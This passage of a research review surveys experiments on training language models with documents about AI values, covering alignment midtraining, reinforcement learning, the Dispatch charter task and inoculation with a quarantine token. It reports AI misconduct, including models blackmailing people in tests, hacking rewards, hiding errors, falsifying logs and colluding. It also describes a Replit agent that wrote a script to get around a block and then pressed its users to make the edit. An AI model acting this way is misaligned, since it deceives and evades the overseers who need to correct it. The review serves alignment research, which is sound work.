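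Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six open models, as closely as the published materials allowed. This gave twelve values of I, one for each combination of model and document set. Six were clearly positive, one was borderline, and five were too close to zero to show an effect in either direction. Llama's interaction was +0.16 for pro-American values but −0.04 for affordability, while Mistral Nemo's were +0.01 and +0.20. The researchers trained each version only once. Documents evidently can change what a model learns from demonstrations, but not reliably, at least with models and document sets of this size.

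### From simple conversations to blackmail scenarios

Li and colleagues then tried the method on the agentic misalignment test. They wrote a model spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of shutdown can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. The spec also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single question-and-answer exchanges, much simpler than the test's long tasks with email and tools.

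The table shows how often the models did the harmful thing.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then those demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

"Written-out reasoning" means that each demonstration includes the thinking that leads to the reply, so the model can learn the motive as well as the action. Demonstrations with reasoning are a stronger baseline than conversations alone, and adding the documents still improved the results. Documents followed by demonstrations without reasoning also did better than demonstrations with reasoning alone. This second result could be useful to developers who monitor a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, because training the reasoning directly might make it a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

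The two Qwen models had already been through post-training. Li and colleagues explain that they wanted to see whether the method could reduce misalignment in models already in use, and that they would normally train a base model on the documents first. When Baines and colleagues ran the test on the released models, the combined training gave 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3, close to the original figures.

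Documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Qwen2.5 trained with the documents did about as well as Qwen2.5 trained without them on 40 times as many demonstrations. For Qwen3, the factor was 60 for demonstrations without reasoning and 10 for demonstrations with it.

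The advantage disappeared when Qwen3 was trained on the largest amounts of demonstrations with reasoning, and misalignment was close to zero with or without documents. The test may have become too easy to show any remaining difference. Alternatively, because demonstrations with reasoning include the motive explicitly, enough of them may teach a model whatever it would have learned from the documents. Li and colleagues say the method might not scale to heavy post-training for reasoning, and that harder tests are needed to find out.

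### When a few demonstrations favour another motive

In these experiments, the demonstrations either agreed with the documents or left the motive open. Baines and colleagues also tested what happens when a few demonstrations contradict the documents. They used a task called Dispatch, in which AI clerks assign crews to voyages by charter or by cost. The charter has no rules about cost. A crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage needs. Among the qualifying crews, the one with the fewest voyages that year comes first, and further rules settle ties.

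In one demonstration, a night-shift worker needs a crew for a five-day voyage with three sailors. Five crews are available, and only one, Kest, has enough skill. Kest charges a fee of 40 coins, 20 coins per sailor per day, and 65 for its specialty, which makes

40 + (20 × 3 × 5) + 65 = 405 coins

The next cheapest crew would cost 510 coins. The assistant names Kest without explaining why, and a clerk with either motive would have made the same choice. If Kest's fee were 200 coins, hiring Kest would cost 565 in total, more than the next crew, and the two motives would lead to different choices. The researchers could produce either kind of case by changing the prices.

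The researchers trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, on documents about charter-following clerks, documents about profit-seeking clerks, or unrelated text. After general chat training, each version learned from 8,192 Dispatch demonstrations. For some versions, all the demonstrations were ambiguous. For others, 164 (2%) showed a choice that clearly favoured one motive. They then tested the models on new cases in which the motives disagreed. Each table cell gives the share of choices that followed the charter, then the share that went to the cheapest crew. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

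| Documents about | All demonstrations ambiguous | 164 favour profit | 164 favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| Neither | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| Profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

When the demonstrations were ambiguous, the documents largely determined how the models behaved. But with 164 demonstrations that favoured profit, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time, down from 90%. With 164 demonstrations that favoured the charter, the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

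Only 164 demonstrations, 2% of the total, carried any information about the motive, and all of them favoured profit over the charter. The other 8,028 fitted both motives equally well. Suppose (with invented error rates) that a charter-following clerk picks the cheap, unqualified crew 2% of the time and a profit-seeking clerk picks it 98% of the time. By the updating rule, a single such choice multiplies the odds of the profit motive by 0.98 / 0.02 = 49, which turns odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the charter into odds of more than 5 to 1 against it. On this account, it is surprising that the documents still had any effect after 164 examples.

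The documents still had some effect after conflicting demonstrations. When 164 demonstrations favoured profit, the charter documents added 8 points compared with unrelated text, down from 53. In the reverse case, the profit documents added 37 points both before and after the conflicting demonstrations. Those demonstrations made both the model trained on profit documents and the one trained on unrelated text choose the cheapest crew much less often, but the gap between them remained. This was the only clear case of resistance the researchers found. On a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the same gap shrank from 37 points to 6. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so the lasting 37-point gap may be a fluke.

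Another result is hard to explain with the updating rule. The researchers tried a mixture in which 80% of the demonstrations were ambiguous, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit. If the model could only learn one of two motives, the opposing examples would cancel out and the documents would determine which one it learned. Instead, the documents lost most of their effect. A clerk who sometimes follows the charter and sometimes picks the cheapest crew fits this data better than a clerk with only one motive, and the model may have learned this mixed behaviour.

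### When following the charter costs more

In the main tests, the crew that the charter selected cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest. Baines and colleagues also varied this ratio. After ambiguous demonstrations, the charter-trained model kept following the charter as the extra cost rose. After the 164 demonstrations that favoured profit, it followed the charter less often even when the extra cost was small, and far less often as the cost rose. Its remaining preference for the charter looks more like one consideration among several than a rule. This would be a serious weakness in a disposition such as honesty, which matters most when it requires a large sacrifice.

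The researchers also tried to strengthen the link between documents and demonstrations. Adding remarks to the ambiguous demonstrations, such as a sign-off saying that the clerk had acted under the charter, had little effect on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Mentioning the charter by name to a larger model during the test didn't noticeably help either, although giving it the full rules did.

The documents' content mattered more. About half of the charter documents worked through a particular case, and the rest only described how clerks apply the rules. After ambiguous demonstrations, the 12-billion-parameter model followed the charter 22% of the time with no charter documents, 65% with the full collection, and 37% with the same amount of text but no worked cases. Much of the effect therefore came from documents that already resembled demonstrations.

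Dispatch is an artificial task with one-line answers, and little besides the documents would lead a model to follow its charter. Ordinary text contains many reasons to be honest, so a few bad examples might weaken a model's honesty less.

### Contradicting a broader spec

In their reproduction of the agentic misalignment experiment, Baines and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 answer each training question in a way that went against the spec, and replaced some of the good replies with these bad ones. With no bad replies, Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 6% of the test runs if it had read the documents and in 44% if it had not. With 2% bad replies, the rates were 31% and 65%. With 20%, the model that had read the documents misbehaved in 67% of runs, the same rate as the original model. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80% of the replies were bad.

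The documents kept more of their effect here than the charter documents did in Dispatch. One likely reason is that the remaining demonstrations clearly showed the assistant following the spec, so they supported the same motive as the documents. The models trained on the documents did better than those without them at every share of bad replies that the researchers tried. Baines and colleagues nevertheless found the method much less robust than the original paper had suggested. In the original version of this experiment, the Qwen2.5 model trained on the documents already misbehaved about 50% of the time before any bad replies were added, which left little room for them to make it worse. The same paper reports a rate of 5% elsewhere.

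Demonstrations can also weaken the effect of documents without contradicting them. In *Constitutional Midtraining*, Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about Anthropic's constitution, then trained these and a version without the documents on ordinary conversations. The conversations made every version more likely to blackmail someone, but the versions with documents still did so about 19 percentage points less often than the version without. Before the conversations, the versions with documents had also done better under pressure from a user and when values conflicted, but these advantages disappeared afterwards. The researchers suggest that documents may change a model's default behaviour more durably than its ability to resist pressure.

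In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 3,000 documents scored 77% on a test of compassion towards animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The difference disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated chat training.

### Controlling which traits spread

The same post-training examples can teach a model both useful and harmful behavior. For instance, tasks that reward passing software tests might teach it both to program better and to cheat. Removing every bad example could also remove much of the useful training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether documents can let the useful behavior spread to other situations without the harmful behavior.

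A simpler technique, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the bad behaviour. The behaviour is then no longer evidence of a malicious character, just as insecure code isn't when it is written on request. O'Brien and colleagues replaced this instruction with an invented token that got its meaning only from the documents. The documents describe it as marking a quarantine mode, in which AI systems misbehave so that researchers can study their failures. Outside that mode, they behave well. A developer can stop a finished model from writing the token, so that it can't put itself into quarantine mode.

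The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of these documents, then on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned the token. Finally, they trained it on about 18,000 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous medical, financial or sporting advice. The prompts in these conversations placed the model in quarantine mode. In some versions the advice was in German, capital letters, verse or Shakespearean English, and this style represented a harmless trait that a developer would want to keep.

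When they tested the model without the token, it gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but no special documents. Its average misalignment on six other tests was 17%, compared with 41%. The writing styles still spread. But ordinary inoculation prompting reduced harmful advice further, did about as well on the other tests, and spread the styles at least as well.

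The documents' meaning explains only part of the result. The researchers also wrote documents in which quarantine mode merely makes an AI steer every conversation toward baking or the Golden Gate Bridge. Those documents reduced misalignment too, but by less.

Some prompts also increased harmful advice without the quarantine token. Telling the model in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate from 21% to 51%. The word "simulation" raised it to 43% and "sandbox" to 38%. None of these prompts had this effect before the training on dangerous advice. Developers often run AI agents in sandboxes, so a model trained this way could encounter such a cue in normal use.

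The method's effectiveness also depended on the amount of documents and the model. It worked best with 300 million tokens of documents and got worse with more, possibly because the many examples of misbehaviour began to outweigh the condition attached to them, as in negation neglect. It did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model. On a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced misalignment in the other tests but did not reduce harmful advice.

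Results were more encouraging in one reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded the model only for dangerous advice. Training on documents covering several kinds of misbehaviour was the only approach that kept misalignment near zero outside quarantine mode in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When the researchers also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better. A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* says another researcher's attempt at inoculation midtraining left models more misaligned.

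### What the post-training data would have to be like

To use the quarantine method, a developer must know which part of the training data mixes good and bad lessons and add the token there. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not know this in practice. Their harmful examples were also blatant and all of one kind. A developer who could recognise real harmful examples as easily might remove them instead, unless they also taught something valuable.

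Li and colleagues' strong results depend on demonstrations that support the documents or are ambiguous about the motive. Companies try to meet this condition. Anthropic, for example, says in *Claude's Constitution* that it aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with that document. Documents should also help most when demonstrations are scarce or very different from the situations that matter.

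The Dispatch result applies if a model's post-training data rarely shows which motive is at work and the few examples that do show it favour the wrong one. Baines and colleagues expect real training pipelines to contain such conflicts, but they didn't measure how often. A low overall percentage of examples favouring the wrong motive would be little reassurance, because a million harmless recipes would not dilute the effect of 164 examples of an assistant hiding a failed test.

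In Dispatch, 164 demonstrations that clearly favoured the charter raised the model without any special documents from 37% to 77%, compared with the 90% that the charter documents achieved with ambiguous demonstrations. When people can write clear examples of the right motive, a small number may have much of the same effect as millions of tokens of documents. Documents are more useful when people can describe the motive but can't produce or recognise the conduct that would demonstrate it.

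## Whether the effect survives reinforcement learning

Developers can read demonstrations before training a model to imitate them, but they can't review in advance what a model will learn from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever the model tries that scores well, including behaviour that no document or demonstration contained. Reinforcement learning also accounts for a growing share of training. If it removes what a model learned from documents, alignment pretraining will have little effect on the models that companies release.

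Experiments at OpenAI and Anthropic gave different answers, and people were arguing about the question before either company published its results.

### Why later training might matter more

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025) sets out the sceptical view. Critics had told the forecasting group that its scenario about dangerous AI might help bring such AI about. The group replied that pretraining is "a minority influence" on a model's alignment, and that post-training for values and post-training for problem-solving both matter much more.

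The group's main evidence is how existing assistants behave. Claude was trained on a great deal of fiction about murderous robots but doesn't act like them. It seems to care more about altruism and animal rights than most people who write online, which the group attributes to details of Anthropic's training. Even unintended faults, such as sycophancy, usually reflect what post-training rewarded.

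AI Futures Project expects training on hard problems to become a stronger influence than pretraining data. The group argues that long practice at solving hard problems, even in mathematics and programming, which look neutral, will teach a model to value success and power. It cites an AI agent on the coding platform Replit that edited a file after its users told it not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the edit themselves.

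The group also expected training for reasoning to grow from 1–10% of compute to half by 2026. It guessed that this training's influence on values would grow too, but admits it has no formal argument for that. Compute is probably a poor measure of influence, since 164 short demonstrations in the Dispatch task had more influence than 190 million tokens of documents.

This argument is mostly about text that happens to be on the web, so it doesn't rule out deliberately training a model on documents chosen to shape it. The group would welcome proof that stories about AI shape models, because a developer could then supply a million stories in which AI systems behave well.

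### Why a good starting point might last

One reader of the essay objected that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining whenever a situation is unlike its post-training. Kutasov and colleagues reached a similar view when they investigated why Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded this behaviour, or it might have failed to remove something the model had already learned. To find out which, they ran a small version of their post-training, focused on alignment data, on one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku-class models. Misbehaviour fell slightly, then levelled off early in training.

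They concluded that post-training had mostly left a gap, since safety training at the time included hardly any tasks with tools. If so, what a model learned earlier can determine its behaviour wherever later training has such gaps, however much compute that training uses. Tice and colleagues had found that documents about well-behaved AIs still helped after preference training, but they didn't test reinforcement learning.

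Reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from because it can reward only what the model tries. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes evidence of this for abilities. In one study it cites, the gains from reinforcement learning depended on whether tasks lay near the edge of what the model could already do. In another, extra pretraining on text rich in particular reasoning habits allowed a model that had plateaued to improve again. Dispositions may work similarly. For example, of two models, only the one that had read about Pangolin found the reward for answering in German.

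A simple calculation shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose a model can finish a task by cheating, with probability p, or by working honestly. Its average score is

J = p · R(cheat) + (1 − p) · R(honest)

If a single parameter θ controls the choice, with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), then the gradient that reinforcement learning follows is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p) · [R(cheat) − R(honest)]

When cheating and honesty score equally well, the gradient is zero and the scores give the model no reason to change. A good disposition would then last. When cheating scores better, the gradient always favours it, but only weakly if the model rarely cheats. With a step size and score difference of 1, the number of steps before the model cheats half the time is about

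(1 − p)/p − p/(1 − p) + 2 ln[(1 − p)/p]

where p is now the starting probability. This comes to about 13 steps for a model that starts out cheating 10% of the time, and about 108 for one that starts at 1%. Documents that lowered the starting rate from 10% to 1% would delay the cheating eightfold but would not prevent it.

Real models use the same parameters for many tasks, so training one on mathematics could change how often it lies even if no score depended on whether it lied.

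### OpenAI's experiment with reasoning training

OpenAI tested whether documents still have an effect after the kind of reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini that had completed ordinary pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 of the good-AI documents from Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of bad-AI documents, without mixing in ordinary text. They didn't train the third on either set.

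All three versions then learned to reason, first from supervised examples and later through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it might have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect. The finished models scored about equally well on science questions and competitive programming, so differences in ability can't explain differences in behaviour.

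The researchers tested the models in situations that were progressively less like the documents.

| Type of test | What the models faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The article and textbook questions from Tice and colleagues | The good-AI model did best and the bad-AI model worst |
| Chat | Seven tests, including blackmail, sabotage of oversight and deception in continuations of real ChatGPT conversations | The good-AI and bad-AI models were similar on five tests, and each did better on one |
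| Agent tasks | Opportunities to break rules secretly, and programming problems that only cheating could solve | No significant difference on average |

On the multiple-choice questions, the gaps between the models were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and they were even smaller on the textbook questions. All three models scored much better than the earlier models. During reinforcement learning, the bad-AI model's score rose and then fell, while the other two models' scores stayed level or fell slightly.

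In the chat tests, the good-AI model did better on blackmail, and the bad-AI model did better on a set of difficult trade-offs in fields such as health, economics and law. Both did at least as well as the model without documents on every chat test, and clearly better on those two. The researchers suggest that reading about AI alignment may have made the subject more salient to the models, however the AI in the documents behaved.

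No model was consistently best on the agent tests either. The good-AI model did best on tests of falsifying logs and colluding with other agents, but worst on a test of checking long documents. The researchers have no good explanation for why bad-AI documents sometimes gave better results. Their best guess is that these documents make failures more noticeable to the model, so it needs less reinforcement learning to learn good behaviour.

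OpenAI says the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training. But the gap on the multiple-choice questions survived that training, so reinforcement learning can't have erased everything the models learned from the documents. The documents may have had little influence on realistic behaviour to begin with.

A gap can also close because the other models improve. Scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during reinforcement learning, even though it included no safety training. This is some evidence against the prediction that training on mathematics and programming makes models seek power, at least for a model of this size on tests like these.

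The researchers call these early negative results and remain interested in other versions of the method. They tried only one kind of document, and 340 million tokens may not have been enough. The effect might last better if the documents were added earlier in pretraining. They also warn that such training might make a model better at recognising tests, so that it scores well without being more aligned, or might make its misconduct harder to monitor.

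### Anthropic's experiment with harmlessness training

Kutasov and colleagues started their experiment with four versions of a Haiku-class model:

- The baseline had only general chat and agent training, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics and programming.
- The documents version read documents about Claude's constitution before the same general training.
- The harmlessness version read the documents, then learned from high-quality examples of harmless behaviour.
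- The values version read the documents, then learned from examples in which the assistant answers questions about its own values and beliefs.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. They tested the models throughout training on the agentic misalignment scenarios, questions about the constitution, and a broader automated assessment of alignment. The versions that started out more aligned stayed more aligned throughout, misbehaving less and showing more of the actively admirable behaviour the researchers were looking for. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthen each other's effects. They are still puzzled that reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of facts about the constitution but not their answers to open-ended questions about values.

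Only the comparison between the baseline and the documents version isolates the effect of the documents, since the other two versions also had better examples. The choice of rewards matters more. The researchers picked tasks that targeted harmlessness because these seemed most likely to reduce misbehaviour and so let the baseline catch up. The experiment therefore shows that the documents still made a difference after this safety training, which is useful to a developer. But the rewards and the documents both discouraged misbehaviour, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model is rewarded for solving hard problems.

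Anthropic's released models provide some indirect evidence. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in the agentic misalignment test, and these models also went through reinforcement learning to improve their abilities. But Haiku 4.5 was trained on scenarios much like the test. Later models were trained on better examples and more varied safety tasks as well as the documents, so we can't tell from their results how much the documents contributed.

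### When both motives earn the same reward

The Dispatch task allows a more controlled comparison, because researchers can use the same ambiguous cases for imitation or for reinforcement learning. In these cases, the crew that the charter selects is also the cheapest, so a correct answer earns the same reward whichever motive produced it. By the calculation above, these rewards should not change the model's motive.

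For this experiment, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* used a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model that could reason reliably. The researchers trained the base version on 190 million tokens of charter documents, then added the resulting change in parameters to Google's finished version, a technique they call grafting. A comparison model got the same treatment with 50 million tokens of unrelated text.

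After imitation, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34%. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, they raised it by only 8%, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. The drop may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the paper's full results give 40% and 20% for what appear to be the same two models after imitation, a difference of 20 points.

When the models could reason in writing, the documents had a moderate effect, which 256 steps of reinforcement learning reduced slightly. The charter-trained model often used ideas from the charter in its reasoning, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still picked the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

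One possible reason is that following the charter was harder than minimising cost. Following the charter means checking several qualifications and then applying tie-breaking rules in order, while minimising cost means adding up prices. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model answering without written reasoning gets the charter calculation right 50% of the time and the cost calculation right 70% of the time. Minimising cost then earns 0.2 more reward on average, so reinforcement learning favours it even though every correct answer fits both motives. Before any training on the task, the charter model already chose the cheapest crew more often (32% of the time) than the charter's crew (26%). The researchers didn't test this explanation, and imitation might also favour the easier calculation to some extent.

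If the explanation is right, training on a task can reinforce a bad motive without rewarding a bad answer. A programming agent that cares only about passing tests and one that cares about the user may both write correct code, but the first may pass the tests slightly more often.

### Documents about compassion for animals

*Alignment midtraining for animals* found almost the opposite pattern: supervised training weakened the effect. Most of its midtraining documents resembled institutional reports and policy papers, and they presented concern for animals as a normal part of competent decision-making. The researchers tested models with 26 questions about situations such as farming, wildlife management and encounters with unknown species, and another model judged the answers.

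The table shows how the documents' early lead over training on questions and answers faded during unrelated chat training.

| Unrelated chat examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents lost most of their effect within the first 2,500 examples, and the other model then improved enough to close the remaining gap. The comparison had favoured the documents, which contained about 27 times as many tokens on the subject.

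In a separate experiment, ordinary supervised chat training greatly reduced compassion for animals, but reinforcement learning did not. The reward came from a small model that scored answers for general helpfulness, so the scores probably depended little on whether an answer showed compassion or indifference. The result fits the idea that reinforcement learning doesn't change a disposition when the scores don't depend on it. It could also mean that this round of reinforcement learning changed the model less than the supervised training did.

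The researchers suggest that the order of training explains why their effect faded while Tice and colleagues' effect lasted. They added documents to a model that was already an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues started from base models. That could explain the results in the table, but the separate experiment also started from a base model, and supervised training weakened the effect there too.

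The gain in compassion towards people held up better. Models trained on the animal documents also scored higher on this measure than models trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after chat training. All of these experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and a few thousand documents, so they are weak evidence about what a large company's training would do.

### When the reward favours misconduct

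*Shallow Beliefs* examined reinforcement learning that rewards cheating. Models that learn to hack their rewards can become misaligned in other ways. The researchers hoped to prevent this wider misalignment by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. They then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests that an honest solution would fail.

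The documents changed the model's answers about reward hacking, even when it was challenged. But after learning to hack, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. On a combined measure where higher is worse, its four runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, while five runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. It also learned to hack sooner. Stating in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable did prevent the wider misalignment in models trained without the documents.

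In another experiment, the researchers used documents to connect reward hacking with particular ethical views, and models that learned to hack then adopted those views. They infer that documents can guide reinforcement learning by creating a new association but do not easily replace an existing one. This may limit documents about good AIs, because ordinary pretraining text already connects advanced AI with deception and takeover.

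The quarantine documents from the previous section worked better. They kept misbehaviour near zero outside quarantine mode when reinforcement learning rewarded dangerous advice. Their content mattered even more than in supervised training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* reports that the documents about baking and the Golden Gate Bridge, which had given some protection after supervised training, failed under reinforcement learning. Runs with identical settings also differed widely in when misbehaviour began, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's results, since they come from one run per version.

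### What could explain the different results

The table compares the experiments' designs.

| Study | Documents | Amount | Model | Reinforcement learning | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scenarios about good or bad AI systems | 340 million tokens | Similar to o4-mini | Reasoning, mathematics and programming | Multiple choice, chat and agent tasks |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents about Claude's constitution | Up to 350 million tokens in related experiments | Haiku class | Harmlessness | Agentic misalignment, constitution questions, automated assessment |
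| *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* | AI clerks who follow a charter | 190 million tokens | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | Ambiguous crew assignments | Cases where charter and cost disagree |
| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | Concern for animals | A few thousand documents | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | General helpfulness | Questions about animal welfare |
| *Shallow Beliefs* | Reward hacking as acceptable | 200 million tokens | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Programming tasks that reward cheating | Blackmail, framing a colleague, automated audits |

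OpenAI and Anthropic may have got different results because they rewarded different things. Anthropic rewarded the behaviour its documents described, while OpenAI rewarded correct answers, which both honest and dishonest models could give. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference, since the two companies' collections were similar in size.

Another difference is that Anthropic's documents described Claude by name and explained its values, while OpenAI's were about many invented AI systems. OpenAI's model then trained on reasoning problems that contained little to suggest that it was one of those systems.

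In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections, written to fit a constitution, into about a tenth of their pretraining documents. They later trained the model on conversations in which the assistant spoke in the same voice. The benefits shrank when the conversations didn't match the reflections.

Minder and colleagues' results also support OpenAI's suggestion that documents may have a more lasting effect if they come earlier in training. Models made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas if they saw the reflections from the start of pretraining, but not if they saw them only near the end. The models that saw them late resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards at least as well. The result on dilemmas conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding that late documents work almost as well after post-training. Minder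 and colleagues used only supervised post-training, so it remains unknown whether an early start also helps a disposition survive reinforcement learning.

Finally, the companies measured different things, and their results agree where the tests overlap, with documents about well-behaved AI reducing blackmail in both experiments. Blackmail scenarios resemble the dramatic situations in such documents, whereas many of OpenAI's other tests involved ordinary chats or long technical tasks. But Anthropic's broader assessment also improved, so the choice of tests can't fully explain why the companies' results differed.

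### An experiment that would separate these explanations

Researchers could train three copies of one base model on equal amounts of text, one on constitution documents, one on good-AI scenarios and one on ordinary text. After identical chat training, they would put one copy of each model through reinforcement learning for reasoning and another through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. They would repeat each of these six runs several times, because results vary by chance, and give every model both companies' tests before and after reinforcement learning.

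For each test, let G be a model's lead over the model trained on ordinary text. The share of the lead that survives is

S = G(after) / G(before)

If the rewards explain the conflict, S should be high for both sets of documents after harmlessness training and low for both after reasoning training. If the documents explain it, the constitution documents should keep their lead after either kind of training. If OpenAI's scenarios never affected realistic behaviour, their G should be close to zero on tests of that behaviour even before reinforcement learning. The researchers would need to report the scores as well as S, because a lead can also shrink when the other model improves.

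Further runs could reward convincing but wrong answers, which is the most relevant condition for work that people can't check. The simple calculation predicts that good documents would delay dishonesty in these runs but not prevent it. The results would show whether the delay outlasts a company's actual training.

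## Knowing how a good AI would act and being moved to act that way

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior without changing its knowledge. After such training, one model in the Dispatch task could still quote its charter word for word but picked the cheapest crew anyway.

Document training is especially vulnerable to this problem because the prediction loss rewards knowledge. To predict the next line of a story about an honest AI system, a model has to work out what that system would do. A model that is never honest itself could do this equally well and get the same loss, much as a detective can predict a burglar's next move without wanting to steal.

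### The genie that knows but doesn't care

The worry is older than language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever future its user specifies and steers away from any future in which the user presses its regret button. In one scenario, the user reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and kills them before they can press it, an outcome that fits the specification very well.

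Critics objected that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would surely understand that nobody wanted this. The usual answer became the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". A superintelligent machine could understand a wish better than the person making it and still pursue whatever goal its programmers had built in. The programmers couldn't fix this by telling the machine to do what they meant, because they would have to build that goal in while the machine was still too simple to understand the instruction. By the time it understood, it might have some other goal and no reason to give it up. Yudkowsky later added a note to the essay explaining that it was about what an AI would want, regardless of what the AI could predict or understand.

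The slogan rests on a view of motivation usually credited to the philosopher David Hume, that belief alone never moves anyone to act. Believing that it is raining leads you to get an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. Two clerks may agree that a lie would hurt a customer, but only the one who minds hurting customers will hold back for that reason.

Some philosophers reject this view. They hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel some pull against it, unless they have a failing such as weakness of will. The argument about AI doesn't depend on who is right about people, because it assumes only that someone could build a system that predicts moral judgements accurately without being governed by them. Software that flags cruel comments on a website is already such a system, since it can identify cruelty but has no tendency to avoid it.

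### When a prediction is also an action

The genie has an understanding of the world and a separate goal that determines its actions. A base language model has no obvious separate goal, because it acts by producing the text it predicts.

An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrates the difference. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if the shopper's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if the detective's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what the detective wrote. A language model in pretraining is in the detective's position, because training corrects its predictions when they differ from the document. When a developer runs the model as an agent, the same predicted probabilities determine its next command, as the shopper's list determines what he buys.

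Knowledge and motive still coincide only in part, because a model knows how many characters behave. Take the candid and scheming characters from the persona calculation, which hide an error 2% and 70% of the time. When the model continues a story about the candid AI, it gives an honest report a probability of 98%. But if the model's context makes the candid character only 20% likely as its own role, its chance of reporting an error is

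0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.436

or about 44%. Its knowledge of the candid character is complete. What it lacks is the expectation of being that character, which is the nearest thing to a motive on this account. Documents that only explain what honesty requires would leave the 20% alone, while documents in which AI systems turn out to be honest might raise it.

People still disagree about how much today's assistants weaken the old argument. Some say that these systems follow their users' intentions, so the worry deserves less weight than it had in 2013. Others answer that the hard part was always getting an AI to care, and that an assistant's grasp of common sense is little evidence that it does. The first group replies that the assistants also act on what they understand. Critics also point out that the genie argument relied on the goal being written by hand. Developers can now use one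 model's understanding of ethics to write the training data for another, as they do in document training, so they no longer have to define "good" in code.

### When rewards choose the action

The reply is weaker for a model trained with reinforcement learning on results, because its probabilities then reflect both what a character would plausibly do and what scored well in training.

A standard formula shows how the two combine. Developers often reward results while penalising the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. If p(a) is the starting probability of an action, R(a) its score and β the strength of the penalty, the best policy under this arrangement is

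π(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(R(a) / β)

Suppose a model initially hides an error 2% of the time, and hiding it scores one point more than reporting it. After training, the model hides the error 13% of the time if β is 0.5 and 75% of the time if β is 0.2.

Pretraining documents affect p, the formula's prediction about a character. As the penalty weakens, the scores matter more and the prediction matters less. What the model would say about how an honest AI behaves could stay the same, because no score depended on it. The model would then be much like the genie, with good knowledge of the right conduct but a separate influence selecting its actions.

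### Recall and conduct at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's models gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs and about their own. Kutasov and colleagues read this as a sign that the models weren't fully attached to the Claude persona. The gap remained after they added conversations in which the assistant answers well and in line with the constitution. In terms of the persona calculation, the documents had taught the models Claude's character more thoroughly than they had taught them that they were Claude. But both questions test only what the models say, so the gap can't show which answer better predicts what they would do.

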